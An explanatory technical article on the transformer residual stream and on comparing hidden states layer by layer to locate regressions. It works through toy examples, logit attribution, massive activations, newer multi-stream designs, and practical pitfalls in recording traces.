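# The residual stream of a transformer and the use of layer-by-layer checks to find regressions

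## What the residual stream is and what counts as a regression

The residual stream is a running sum inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. The network keeps one such sum for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each layer adds its result to the sum, and the final value determines the model's prediction. Engineers can record the sum after every layer, so they can compare the internal states of two versions of a model as well as their outputs. This comparison is useful when a change to the model or its software has caused a regression, meaning that something that used to work is now broken. A layer check is a test that looks for signs of a regression in the recorded states.

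### The parts of a transformer

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then uses a table to convert each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. It does all later computation on these vectors, one per token position. Their length, called the model's width, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

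The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each consisting of an attention block followed by an MLP block. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

The attention block moves information between positions using several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position, divides the results by the square root of the head's width, and converts them into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the values, and an output matrix maps the average back to the width of the model.

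The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer, typically by a factor of four, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that restores the original length. In the original transformer, this function set negative entries to zero.

A normalisation step before each block rescales the vector to a standard size so that the block receives inputs in a steady range. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 logits per position. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

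### The running sum

In a classical feed-forward network each layer replaces the representation that came before it, a contrast that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws. A transformer layer adds to it instead. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the step in two halves:

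$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The order matters: the MLP block works on a state that already includes the attention block's output from the same layer. Substituting each line into the next, all the way down to the embedding $h_0$, gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

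The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. The hidden state after any layer is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far.

For example, suppose a toy model has two layers, three numbers per token, no normalisation, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog". The unembedding uses the first number as the logit for "cat" and the second as the logit for "dog". The embedding is (1, 0, 2). In layer 1, the attention block adds (0, 1, 0) and the MLP block adds (2, 0, −1), which makes the stream (3, 1, 1). The blocks of layer 2 together add (1, 0, 0), which makes the final state (4, 1, 1). The logits are therefore 4 and 1, and the model outputs "cat". The third number doesn't enter the logits directly, but a block in layer 2 could still use it.

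The sum is exact, but its terms depend on one another. Each block computes its output from the state it receives, so changing an early term changes many later ones.

The equations above leave out normalisation. Barez and colleagues justify this because, for a fixed input, most of the operation folds into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a single rescaling factor. The omission also matters less because modern models normalise a copy of the stream before each block and leave the sum unchanged. The original transformer normalised the sum after each addition, and *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) gives the uninterrupted additive path as the reason most language models have moved away from that design.

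Two large models released in 2026 depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a stream of several parallel vectors per token, $X_\ell$, with the update

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

Here $A_\ell$ blends the parallel vectors into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_\ell$ mixes the vectors with each other at every step. The entries of $B_\ell$ are non-negative and its rows and columns each sum to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the stream. Unrolling still gives a sum, but later mixing matrices reweight every term. The other departure is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. In its announcement, Kimi describes a mechanism that retrieves earlier representations selectively rather than accumulating them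 uniformly. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each block receives a weighted mixture of the embedding and earlier block outputs, with learned weights.

These designs matter when comparing internal states. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of multi-stream models, most existing interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The plain recurrence is still standard, and the rest of the subject is easiest to learn on it.

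### Two views of the stream

The term "residual stream" comes from Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trace the construction to highway networks and LSTMs (two earlier designs that also carry a state forward by addition) and to the residual networks of image recognition. Other writers had often called the vectors at every layer "embeddings", but Elhage and colleagues objected that this name suggests a vector about only the current token. They believed that the stream often holds information about other tokens too.

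On one view, the residual stream is a guess at the output that builds up layer by layer. This idea was around before it was applied to language models. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) found that the first few layers of residual networks tended to build new representations, while higher layers refined them. For transformers, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compared the prediction implied by the running sum at each layer with the model's final output, and found that roughly a third of predictions were settled in the bottom few layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) treats each layer as an incremental update to a prediction of the next token. It decodes the intermediate hidden states into probabilities over the vocabulary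 and finds that these predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final one.

The other view, from Elhage and colleagues, treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. One block writes by adding a vector, and a later block, perhaps many layers up, reads by applying its input weights to the normalised sum. Induction heads are the standard example. An attention head in an early layer writes into each position which token came just before it. A head in a later layer finds the position where that stored token matches the current one and copies the token found there, which lets the model continue a phrase that has already appeared in the text. The early head's output is therefore an input for a later block rather than a guess about the next word.

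The two views are compatible because they describe different parts of the same vector. The unembedding is much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly involve a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between blocks. A hidden state halfway through the model can therefore hold both a rough prediction and a good deal of intermediate information. Someone comparing two versions of a model needs both views. Decoding each state into tokens will show where the predictions diverge, but a difference in the intermediate information may disrupt a later layer without showing up in the decoded tokens.

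### What counts as a regression

A regression is something that a model or its software did correctly before a change and does wrongly after it. The definition requires an earlier version and a standard of correctness. A wrong answer that both versions give is not a regression, and neither is a change from one acceptable phrasing to another. Regressions fall into three kinds according to what changed, and what a comparison of hidden states can prove differs greatly between them.

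Engineers often keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and change the code that runs them. They may move the model to a new inference program, replace a routine that runs on the graphics processor, or split the computation across more machines. The weights, the architecture and the test inputs stay fixed, so both versions should compute the same mathematical function, and their hidden states should agree at every layer up to rounding error. This error arises because computers add long lists of numbers with limited precision, so the result depends slightly on the order. DeepSeek's engineers wrote routines that give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference, and under such a guarantee any difference is a fault.

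Training software can have the same kind of error. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for detecting silent bugs in distributed training, which raise no error message but lead to a wrongly trained model. The tool compares intermediate values from the distributed program with those from a trusted implementation on a single device. This kind of regression is the easiest to examine through intermediate values because the trusted implementation provides the correct ones at every layer.

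**The same model with compressed weights.** Developers store weights in fewer bits, for example four instead of sixteen, to save memory and computing time. The architecture and tokenizer stay fixed, and each compressed weight approximates a known original. The two versions still have matching layers and coordinates, so subtracting one hidden state from the other makes sense. But the expected difference is no longer close to zero, because every compressed layer introduces some error. The useful comparison is to find where the error is larger than the compression should cause and whether it affects anything that matters.

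The boundary of this kind of regression has become less clear. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 both had training stages that imposed 4-bit weights on parts of the model so that the weights could adapt to the coarser format. Comparing either model with its version from before such a stage mixes the effect of compression with the effect of training.

**New weights from further training** can make a model worse at something it could do before, whether developers fine-tuned it on new data or trained it with rewards. The architecture and tokenizer usually stay the same, so both versions can process the same tokens. But the training was supposed to change the model, and a large difference between hidden states may be the improvement the developers wanted. Because the size of the difference alone can't distinguish improvement from damage, the comparison has to examine what the states contain and what effects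 they have.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. We therefore shouldn't expect two models trained from separate random starts to share axes. The axes of versions with a common ancestor usually match more closely. Belrose and colleagues trained decoders for the hidden states of LLaMA 13B and applied them unchanged to those of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a general text collection, the match with the final output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte poorer than with decoders trained on Vicuna itself, and on a set of chat conversations they found no significant difference. This is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of models, and longer or more aggressive training could change the representations more.

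### Output checks and layer checks

An output check covers only final logits, generated text or benchmark scores. It is the natural place to start because it is fast, needs few resources and measures what users receive. Barez and colleagues, who otherwise argue for studying model internals, list regression detection among the suitable uses of behavioural tests.

They are poor at saying where a fault lies. Suppose that two versions process the same tokens, and let $\delta$ stand for the new value of a quantity minus the old one. Because each hidden state is a sum, the difference between the two versions is a sum as well:

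$$\delta h_\ell = \delta h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\delta\,\mathrm{Attn}_k + \delta\,\mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

The final logits depend only on the residual stream's final total. In a model of GPT-3's depth, 192 blocks have contributed to that total, and many different combinations of errors could produce the same wrong result. A layer-by-layer check compares the partial totals instead. If the weights are the same and the states agree at all positions after layer 10 but disagree after layer 11, the fault entered in layer 11. Later layers will probably disagree too, perhaps by more, even if their code is correct, because their input is wrong. The first unexpected difference is therefore a better clue than the largest one. When compression or training has altered every layer, the difference has no single starting layer, and finding the harmful part takes more than subtracting one model's states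 from the other's.

Output checks can also miss a fault. Suppose new code makes the MLP block in layer 1 of the toy model add (2, 0, 3) instead of (2, 0, −1). The stream after layer 1 is then (3, 1, 5) instead of (3, 1, 1). If layer 2 doesn't use the third number on this input, it adds (1, 0, 0) as before, and the logits are still exactly 4 and 1. The output check passes, but a comparison after layer 1 shows an error of 4 in the third number. That error could make the answer wrong on another input where layer 2 does use the third number.

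Coarser output checks miss more faults. If a fault lowers the right token's logit from 9 to 7 while the next-highest logit stays at 6, a program that always picks the top token will print the same text and get the same benchmark score. Comparing the logits would catch this fault without examining the model's internals. A layer check can also miss faults, since it only finds those that the chosen inputs trigger.

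A difference inside the model doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. If we rotate the toy model's residual stream and adjust its matrices to match, every hidden state changes but every answer stays the same. A layer check that subtracted one version's hidden states from the other's would show a large difference at every layer, even though there is no regression.

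## How layers write to the stream and read from it

A difference between two versions' hidden states does harm only if a later block, or the unembedding, reads the part that changed. The weight matrices determine which parts of the stream each block can read and write, so engineers can work out much of this before running the model.

### Reading and writing with matrices

A block reads from the stream with its input weights. In an attention head, these are the query, key and value matrices ($W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$); in an MLP block, they are the first of its two matrices. The block's output weights are its last matrix, which produces the vector it writes to the stream. All non-linear steps, such as turning dot products into attention weights, happen between the read and the write.

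Software usually joins the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{i}\, r_i$$

Each head therefore writes to the stream separately, so an engineer who has traced a fault to one attention block can then look for the head responsible.

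Inside a head, the four matrices act in two pairs. Let $h_i$ be the normalised state at the reading position and $h_j$ the one at an earlier position. The score that sets how strongly $i$ attends to $j$ is proportional to $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, and the vector that $j$ supplies is $W_O W_V h_j$. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls $W_Q$ and $W_K$ the QK unit, which determines where a head attends, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ the OV unit, which determines what it moves. The two units can fail separately. Most recent models apply information about word order directly to the queries and keys, so a bug in that code could make a head attend to the wrong tokens while still copying from them correctly.

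The same multiplication works between blocks. Suppose block $k$ writes $W_O^{(k)} r_k$ and a later block $m$ reads the stream with input weights $W_I^{(m)}$. Leaving out normalisation, the later block receives

$$W_I^{(m)}\left(\dots + W_O^{(k)} r_k + \dots\right) = \dots + W_I^{(m)} W_O^{(k)}\, r_k + \dots$$

Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^{(m)} W_O^{(k)}$ the virtual weights between the two blocks. It acts like a direct connection, even if the blocks are dozens of layers apart. For example, in a stream of three numbers, if a head writes only to the second number and a later block reads only the first, the virtual weights between them are zero and the head cannot affect that block directly. A later attention head has three sets of virtual weights with each earlier block, one each for its queries, keys and values.

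Virtual weights help explain why some internal errors are harmless. If a change to the model adds an error $e$ to the stream, the direct effect on block $m$ is $W_I^{(m)} e$ (again up to normalisation), which is zero if $e$ lies in directions the block doesn't read. But large virtual weights only show that an earlier block could affect a later one. On a given input, the earlier block may write nothing relevant, or a block in between may remove what it wrote.

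### Limited width and superposition

Because reading and writing are linear, different blocks can use different subspaces, or sets of directions, of the stream. A single head works with few dimensions, often 64 or 128, in a stream that may have thousands. Two heads can therefore easily write to subspaces that don't overlap, so that neither changes the information the other wrote.

The residual stream doesn't have enough dimensions to give each neuron its own. Each MLP block has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model therefore contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the last 25 layers, which read from the stream, contain about as many again.

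Models seem to use superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. A block that reads one feature then picks up about 1.6% of the strength of any other active feature, which is tolerable if only a few features are active at once. Superposition also means that a single coordinate of the stream usually has no meaning of its own, and that damage to one feature will appear as small changes in many coordinates.

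If width is a bottleneck, a wider stream should make a better model. Testing this in an ordinary transformer takes many more parameters and much more computation, because every matrix that touches the stream has to grow with it. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, calculated that doubling the width of a model shaped like GPT-2 medium doubles its parameters and adds about 94% to its computation. They replaced the vector with a matrix in which blocks store and look up vectors by learned keys, so that doubling the stream adds less than 1% to the parameters or the computation. With streams 2.5 to 4 times as large, their design matched the training loss of a 405-million-parameter transformer while using 25% fewer parameters and 41% fewer training tokens. It also improved when they enlarged the stream and held model size and computation fixed. These results support the bottleneck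 idea, although they tested no model larger than 405 million parameters.

### Erasing an earlier write

A write stays in the stream until another block cancels it. Since blocks can only add, the way to erase something is to read it and write its negative. An MLP block can do this exactly. For any number $x$,

$$-x = \max(0, -x) - \max(0, x)$$

and an MLP that sets negative entries to zero can compute both terms on the right. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of algorithms built by hand into transformer weights, list a construction of this kind. For a target function $f$ that such a network can compute, it builds a block $f'$ with $f'(x) + x = f(x)$, so that the block's output replaces the old state instead of adding to it.

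It is harder to establish whether trained models delete information from the stream. Elhage and colleagues found some MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and some attention heads that mainly attend to the current token and write back the negative of much of what they read. They saw these as hints of "memory management", but noted that these neurons and heads may delete information only under certain conditions.

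Erasure can hide the origin of a fault. For example, suppose a stream has three coordinates and there is no normalisation before each block. The first head writes 2 into coordinate 2, an MLP copies coordinate 2 into coordinate 3, and a later head reads coordinate 2 and subtracts it. In the faulty version, the first head writes 1 instead of 2.

| Step | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
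| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First head writes to coordinate 2 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| MLP copies coordinate 2 into coordinate 3 | (1, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Later head subtracts coordinate 2 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Final RMS normalisation | (0.77, 0, 1.55) | (1.22, 0, 1.22) |

RMS normalisation, the usual kind in current models, divides each entry of a vector by the root mean square of all its entries. For (1, 0, 2), the root mean square is $\sqrt{5/3}$, or about 1.29, so the 2 becomes 1.55.

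Coordinate 2, where the fault happened, is wrong in the middle of the model but normal at the end. Someone who compared only the final states would see an error in coordinate 3 and suspect the MLP that wrote it, which in fact copied its input correctly. Comparing the states after every block shows that they first differ at the first head.

The normalisation also obscures the size of the error. Coordinate 3 fell by half before normalisation but by only 21% after it. Coordinate 1 rose by 58% after normalisation, even though no block changed it in either version, because the rest of the vector shrank.

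### Splitting a logit into contributions

The final hidden state is a sum, and the unembedding is linear, so we can split each logit into one part per block. This is called direct logit attribution. Let $z_0$ be the embedding, let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the writes of the $n$ blocks, and let $h = \sum_i z_i$ be the final state. Let $u_t$ be the row of the unembedding for token $t$, $d$ the width of the stream, and $\gamma$ the vector of learned scales that RMS normalisation applies to its coordinates. Then

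$$\mathrm{logit}_t = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h \rVert}\, h\right) = \sum_{i=0}^{n} u_t \cdot (s \odot z_i), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h \rVert}\,\gamma$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, use this split to treat the blocks as an ensemble, each casting its own vote for the next token. The term for $z_0$ is what the embedding contributes without help from any block. Elhage and colleagues found that this direct path often captures common word pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

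The split is exact, but $s$ depends on the length of the whole vector $h$, so if one block writes more, every other block's share of the logit shrinks.

In the three-coordinate example, suppose the logit for token A is the third normalised coordinate, the logit for token B is the first, and the learned scales are 1. In the correct version, $s$ is 0.77, the MLP contributes 1.55 to A, and the embedding contributes 0.77 to B, so A has the higher logit. In the faulty version, $s$ is 1.22 and the two logits are equal. The embedding is the same in both versions, but its contribution to B rises from 0.77 to 1.22.

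We can separate the two causes. Writing $s'$ and $z_i'$ for the new version, the change in block $i$'s contribution is

$$u_t \cdot (s' \odot z_i') - u_t \cdot (s \odot z_i) = u_t \cdot \big(s' \odot (z_i' - z_i)\big) + u_t \cdot \big((s' - s) \odot z_i\big)$$

The first term is the effect of a change in what the component writes, and the second is the effect of rescaling. For the MLP's contribution to token A, they are −1.22 and +0.90, which add up to the observed fall of 0.32. For the embedding's contribution to token B, the first term is zero, so the whole change comes from rescaling. Attributing the difference between two logits is also better than attributing a single logit, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

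A more serious limitation is that direct logit attribution measures only what each block writes straight to the output, so it misses any block that affects the output only through later blocks. The fault here is in the first head, but in both versions that head contributes exactly zero to both logits, because the later head erased its write and the unembedding doesn't read coordinate 2 anyway. Finding such blocks requires changing a state and running the rest of the model again.

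### How far the stream behaves like an accumulator

The residual stream is literally an accumulator because it holds a running sum. The word also suggests that the sum grows steadily, with each layer adding a similar share, which is only partly true of trained models.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten maths problems. They found that it grew rapidly with depth, while the blocks' writes grew more slowly. This follows partly from the design. Each block reads a normalised input, so before training all blocks write vectors of about the same length. If those writes pointed in unrelated directions, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of their number, and the hundredth write would be about a tenth as long as the stream it joined. A model could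 compensate by learning larger weights in later layers, but training usually penalises large weights.

The measured decline was less smooth than this argument predicts. Layers' contributions relative to the stream held fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. How much an error of a given absolute size matters therefore depends on depth, so a comparison has to take the length of the stream into account.

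**Massive activations.** At a few tokens, a few coordinates of the stream reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical value in their layer, according to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed these massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them, the stream carries them through the middle layers, and one to four late blocks cancel them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP block of layer 7 writes them and the MLP blocks of layers 35 and 36 cancel them. The blocks in between typically change these coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

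The trigger seems quite specific. Sun and colleagues found that the MLP block responsible greatly amplifies inputs that point in one direction. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues traced the onset in six models to the value of a single input coordinate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once the spike has appeared, the state at that token keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the text.

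A huge coordinate affects later blocks less than its size suggests. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that blocks read a normalised state, which depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. RMS normalisation turns the state (1, 2, 2, 1000) into roughly (0.002, 0.004, 0.004, 2). Doubling the last entry to 2000 halves the first three normalised values and leaves the last at 2, so the next block receives almost the same vector. Sun and colleagues say these near-constant states act like extra parameters of the model. They also found that changes to the architecture could suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, so their absence from a retrained model isn't evidence of a regression.

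These large entries can easily mislead a layer check. If two states of 4,096 coordinates share one entry of 1000 and have unrelated values of about 1 everywhere else, their cosine similarity is still about 0.996. The late cancellation is also sensitive to small errors. If a faulty block cancels only 99% of a value of 1000, it leaves 10, which is large compared with ordinary entries.

Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure more generally by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's write and the stream it was added to. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing something, a positive value that it is strengthening something already there, and a value near zero that it is adding something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity was positive for a few layers near the bottom, but most layers in the first half tended to erase. The sign flipped around the middle, at about the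 same depth as the drop in relative contribution, and later layers mostly strengthened what was there.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that writes were approximately at right angles to the stream at every depth in eight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because they studied different models and averaged the absolute value of the cosine, which discards its sign. The cosine can also be small when a layer erases a great deal, and it doesn't show which information the layer removed. For example, if the stream holds a hundred equally strong features at right angles to each other, a write that deletes one of them completely has a cosine of only −0.1 with the whole stream.

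Several groups have divided the layers into phases, but they disagree on how many there are. Lombardo and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer to predict the next token, then tracked how the directions the decoders relied on shifted with depth. They found three phases. The model builds a set of candidate tokens in about the first 20% of the layers, narrows them down over about the next 59%, and writes the chosen token in a form the unembedding can read in the last 21%. In deeper models, the middle phase was longer, while the first and last stayed roughly the same length. Csordás and colleagues, using other measurements, found one main transition halfway through the layers, and they describe earlier work by Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark that distinguished four stages. I don't think the exact boundaries deserve much weight, since they depend on the method.

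An intervention by Csordás and colleagues makes the role of late layers clearer. They skipped one layer at a time, passing its input straight to the next, and measured how much each later layer's write changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the writes of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier one. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier tokens, predictions for later tokens barely changed, except when the skipped layer was one of a few at the very top.

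Late layers matter mostly for the prediction at the current token, so a fault in one should mostly damage that prediction. The damage can still spread when the model is generating text, because a wrong token becomes part of the next input. A fault in an early layer can also spread through later layers to later positions.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models use late layers more on harder problems. They found no sign of this, either on questions with more reasoning steps or on more difficult maths. Small models they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, so the pretrained models' behaviour isn't a necessary feature of transformers. Kamigaito and colleagues showed theoretically that extra layers bring diminishing returns if the layers' outputs are independent given the right answer. They acknowledge that real models can depart from this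 assumption, which is a strong one for blocks that all read the same stream.

### Designs that replace the plain sum

The recent designs that depart from the plain sum also change what a layer-by-layer comparison can conclude. There are two main families.

**Hyper-connections** keep several parallel vectors per token. *go-mHC* (2026) explains that the vectors start as copies of the embedding, and that with a single vector and every mapping set to 1, the design reduces to the ordinary stream. The original version let the model learn any mixing matrix between layers. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reports that this made training severely unstable, because information was no longer guaranteed to be able to pass through a layer unchanged. The effect compounds with depth, so mixing that amplifies a signal by 10% per step amplifies it about 300 times in 60 steps.

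*DeepSeek-V4* uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a design whose limits on the mixing matrices prevent this at any depth. Multiplying any number of these matrices gives a matrix that meets the same limits, as *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes.

The constraint has a useful consequence for comparing versions. Recall the update $X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$, where $B_\ell$ mixes the parallel vectors. Let $\mathbf{1}^\top$ stand for adding the parallel vectors together. Since the columns of $B_\ell$ sum to one, $\mathbf{1}^\top B_\ell = \mathbf{1}^\top$, and therefore

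$$\mathbf{1}^\top X_{\ell+1} = \mathbf{1}^\top X_\ell + c_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

where $c_\ell$ is the sum of the entries of $C_\ell$. The total of the parallel vectors is again a plain running sum, with one weight per write. In practice it's approximate, because the software reaches the constraint by rescaling rows and columns in turn for a fixed number of rounds.

This total is not enough for a layer check, because a fault in $B_\ell$ could move information from one parallel vector to another without changing the total. The next block would then receive the wrong input, because it reads its own blend of the vectors. Engineers need to record every vector and also the mixing weights, which the model can recompute for each input. The vectors may also have different functions. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) trains them towards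 different objectives, and notes that research on how models use their parallel streams after training has only recently begun.

**Attention residuals**, the kind of design in Kimi K3, replace the running sum with a learned weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for a block's input, with $v_0$ for the embedding and $v_i$ for the output of block $i$:

$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \exp\big(q_\ell^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

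The vector $q_\ell$ is a learned parameter of block $\ell$. The normalisation keeps an output from getting a large weight just because its vector is long. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, used this method in a model with 48 billion parameters and found that the blocks' outputs became more uniform in size across depth. The pattern of late contributions in Llama may therefore not hold for such models.

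*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that in a plain stream, subtracting one state from the next gives exactly what the block between them wrote. That doesn't work here, because each block receives its own weighted sum of earlier outputs. If one block receives $0.5v_0 + 0.5v_1$ and the next receives $0.2v_0 + 0.2v_1 + 0.6v_2$, the difference between the two inputs is $-0.3v_0 - 0.3v_1 + 0.6v_2$, which is not the output of any block. A fault can also seem to skip layers. If block 3 produces a wrong output, block 4 may give it a weight of 0.01 and block 9 a weight of 0.5, so a comparison of inputs might show nothing above rounding error until block 9.

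The remedy is to compare the outputs $v_i$ themselves, in order. If the weights and code are supposed to match and every output before block $k$ agrees, a disagreement at block $k$ must come from that block or from the way it averaged the earlier outputs. Comparing $\alpha$ shows which. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant with several independent sets of $\alpha$ per block, all of which would need checking.

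Large models often use a version that saves memory by storing sums over groups of layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with groups of four transformer layers. Later layers read only the completed sums and a partial sum for the current group. A trace of just the completed sums could narrow a fault only to a group of four layers. Finding the exact block would require the individual outputs, which the software may not keep. This model, for example, recomputes its attention outputs during training to avoid storing them.

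## Recording the stream and measuring the difference between two runs

A trace is the set of hidden states that one run of a model produces on a fixed set of inputs. To compare two versions, engineers record a trace from each and measure the difference at every layer and token position. The change under test must be the only difference between the runs, because mismatched text or settings can also change hidden states, sometimes by more than a real fault would.

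### Making two comparable traces

The first step is to fix the inputs and save them as token numbers rather than text, because two programs can split the same sentence into different tokens, for example if only one adds a marker at the start. The traces then differ at the embedding, before any layer has run. If the embeddings agree but the outputs of the first attention block differ, padding may be the cause. Padding tokens make all the prompts in a batch the same length, and attention heads should ignore them.

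The next step is to choose where in each layer to record. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. The state after one layer's MLP is also the state before the next layer's attention, so this takes two recordings per layer. Recording once per layer halves the storage but can't show whether a fault is in the attention block or the MLP block.

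Recording the stream before normalisation is best because normalising discards the state's length, and engineers can still compute the normalised state later. Fast inference programs often add a block's output to the stream and normalise the sum in a single routine, so a recorder attached in the wrong place may capture only the block's output. Some software counts the embedding as layer 0 or returns the last state already normalised. Overlooking these details causes large measured differences at every layer, or only at the last one, even when both programs run the same model correctly.

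Recording the stream at every token position is safer than recording it only at the last token of each prompt. The last token's state determines the next word, but a fault at an earlier position may not affect that state on the chosen prompts. Averaging over positions can hide a large local error, because a relative error of 100% at one token in 500 adds only 0.2% to the mean. The few tokens with massive activations should have their own average.

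The fourth step is to turn off caching. When a model generates text, the software normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Caching and recomputing are mathematically equivalent, but they add numbers in different orders. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared them on three open models in a 16-bit format. The hidden states were identical at every layer while the models processed the prompt, but diverged once the models began generating. In 32-bit arithmetic the difference almost vanished and no token changed. If one run uses the cache and the other doesn't, their hidden states will therefore match across the prompt and differ in the reply.

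With the cache off, the trace also skips the code that generates tokens one at a time, which is the code users depend on. If that code has changed, engineers need a second pair of traces with caching on in both versions.

Fifth, the numerical precision should be the same in both runs. BF16 keeps 7 bits for the fraction, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. In BF16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1, because each is too small to change the result alone. FP32 gives the same answer in both orders.

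Software can also lower the precision without warning. Zhu and colleagues found that the matrix multiplications in one attention routine ran in TF32, which has only 10 fraction bits, instead of FP32 unless they explicitly requested full precision. Such a mismatch usually raises the error throughout the network rather than from one faulty layer onward. Saving FP32 states in BF16 can also change each coordinate by up to 0.4%, which can hide any smaller difference.

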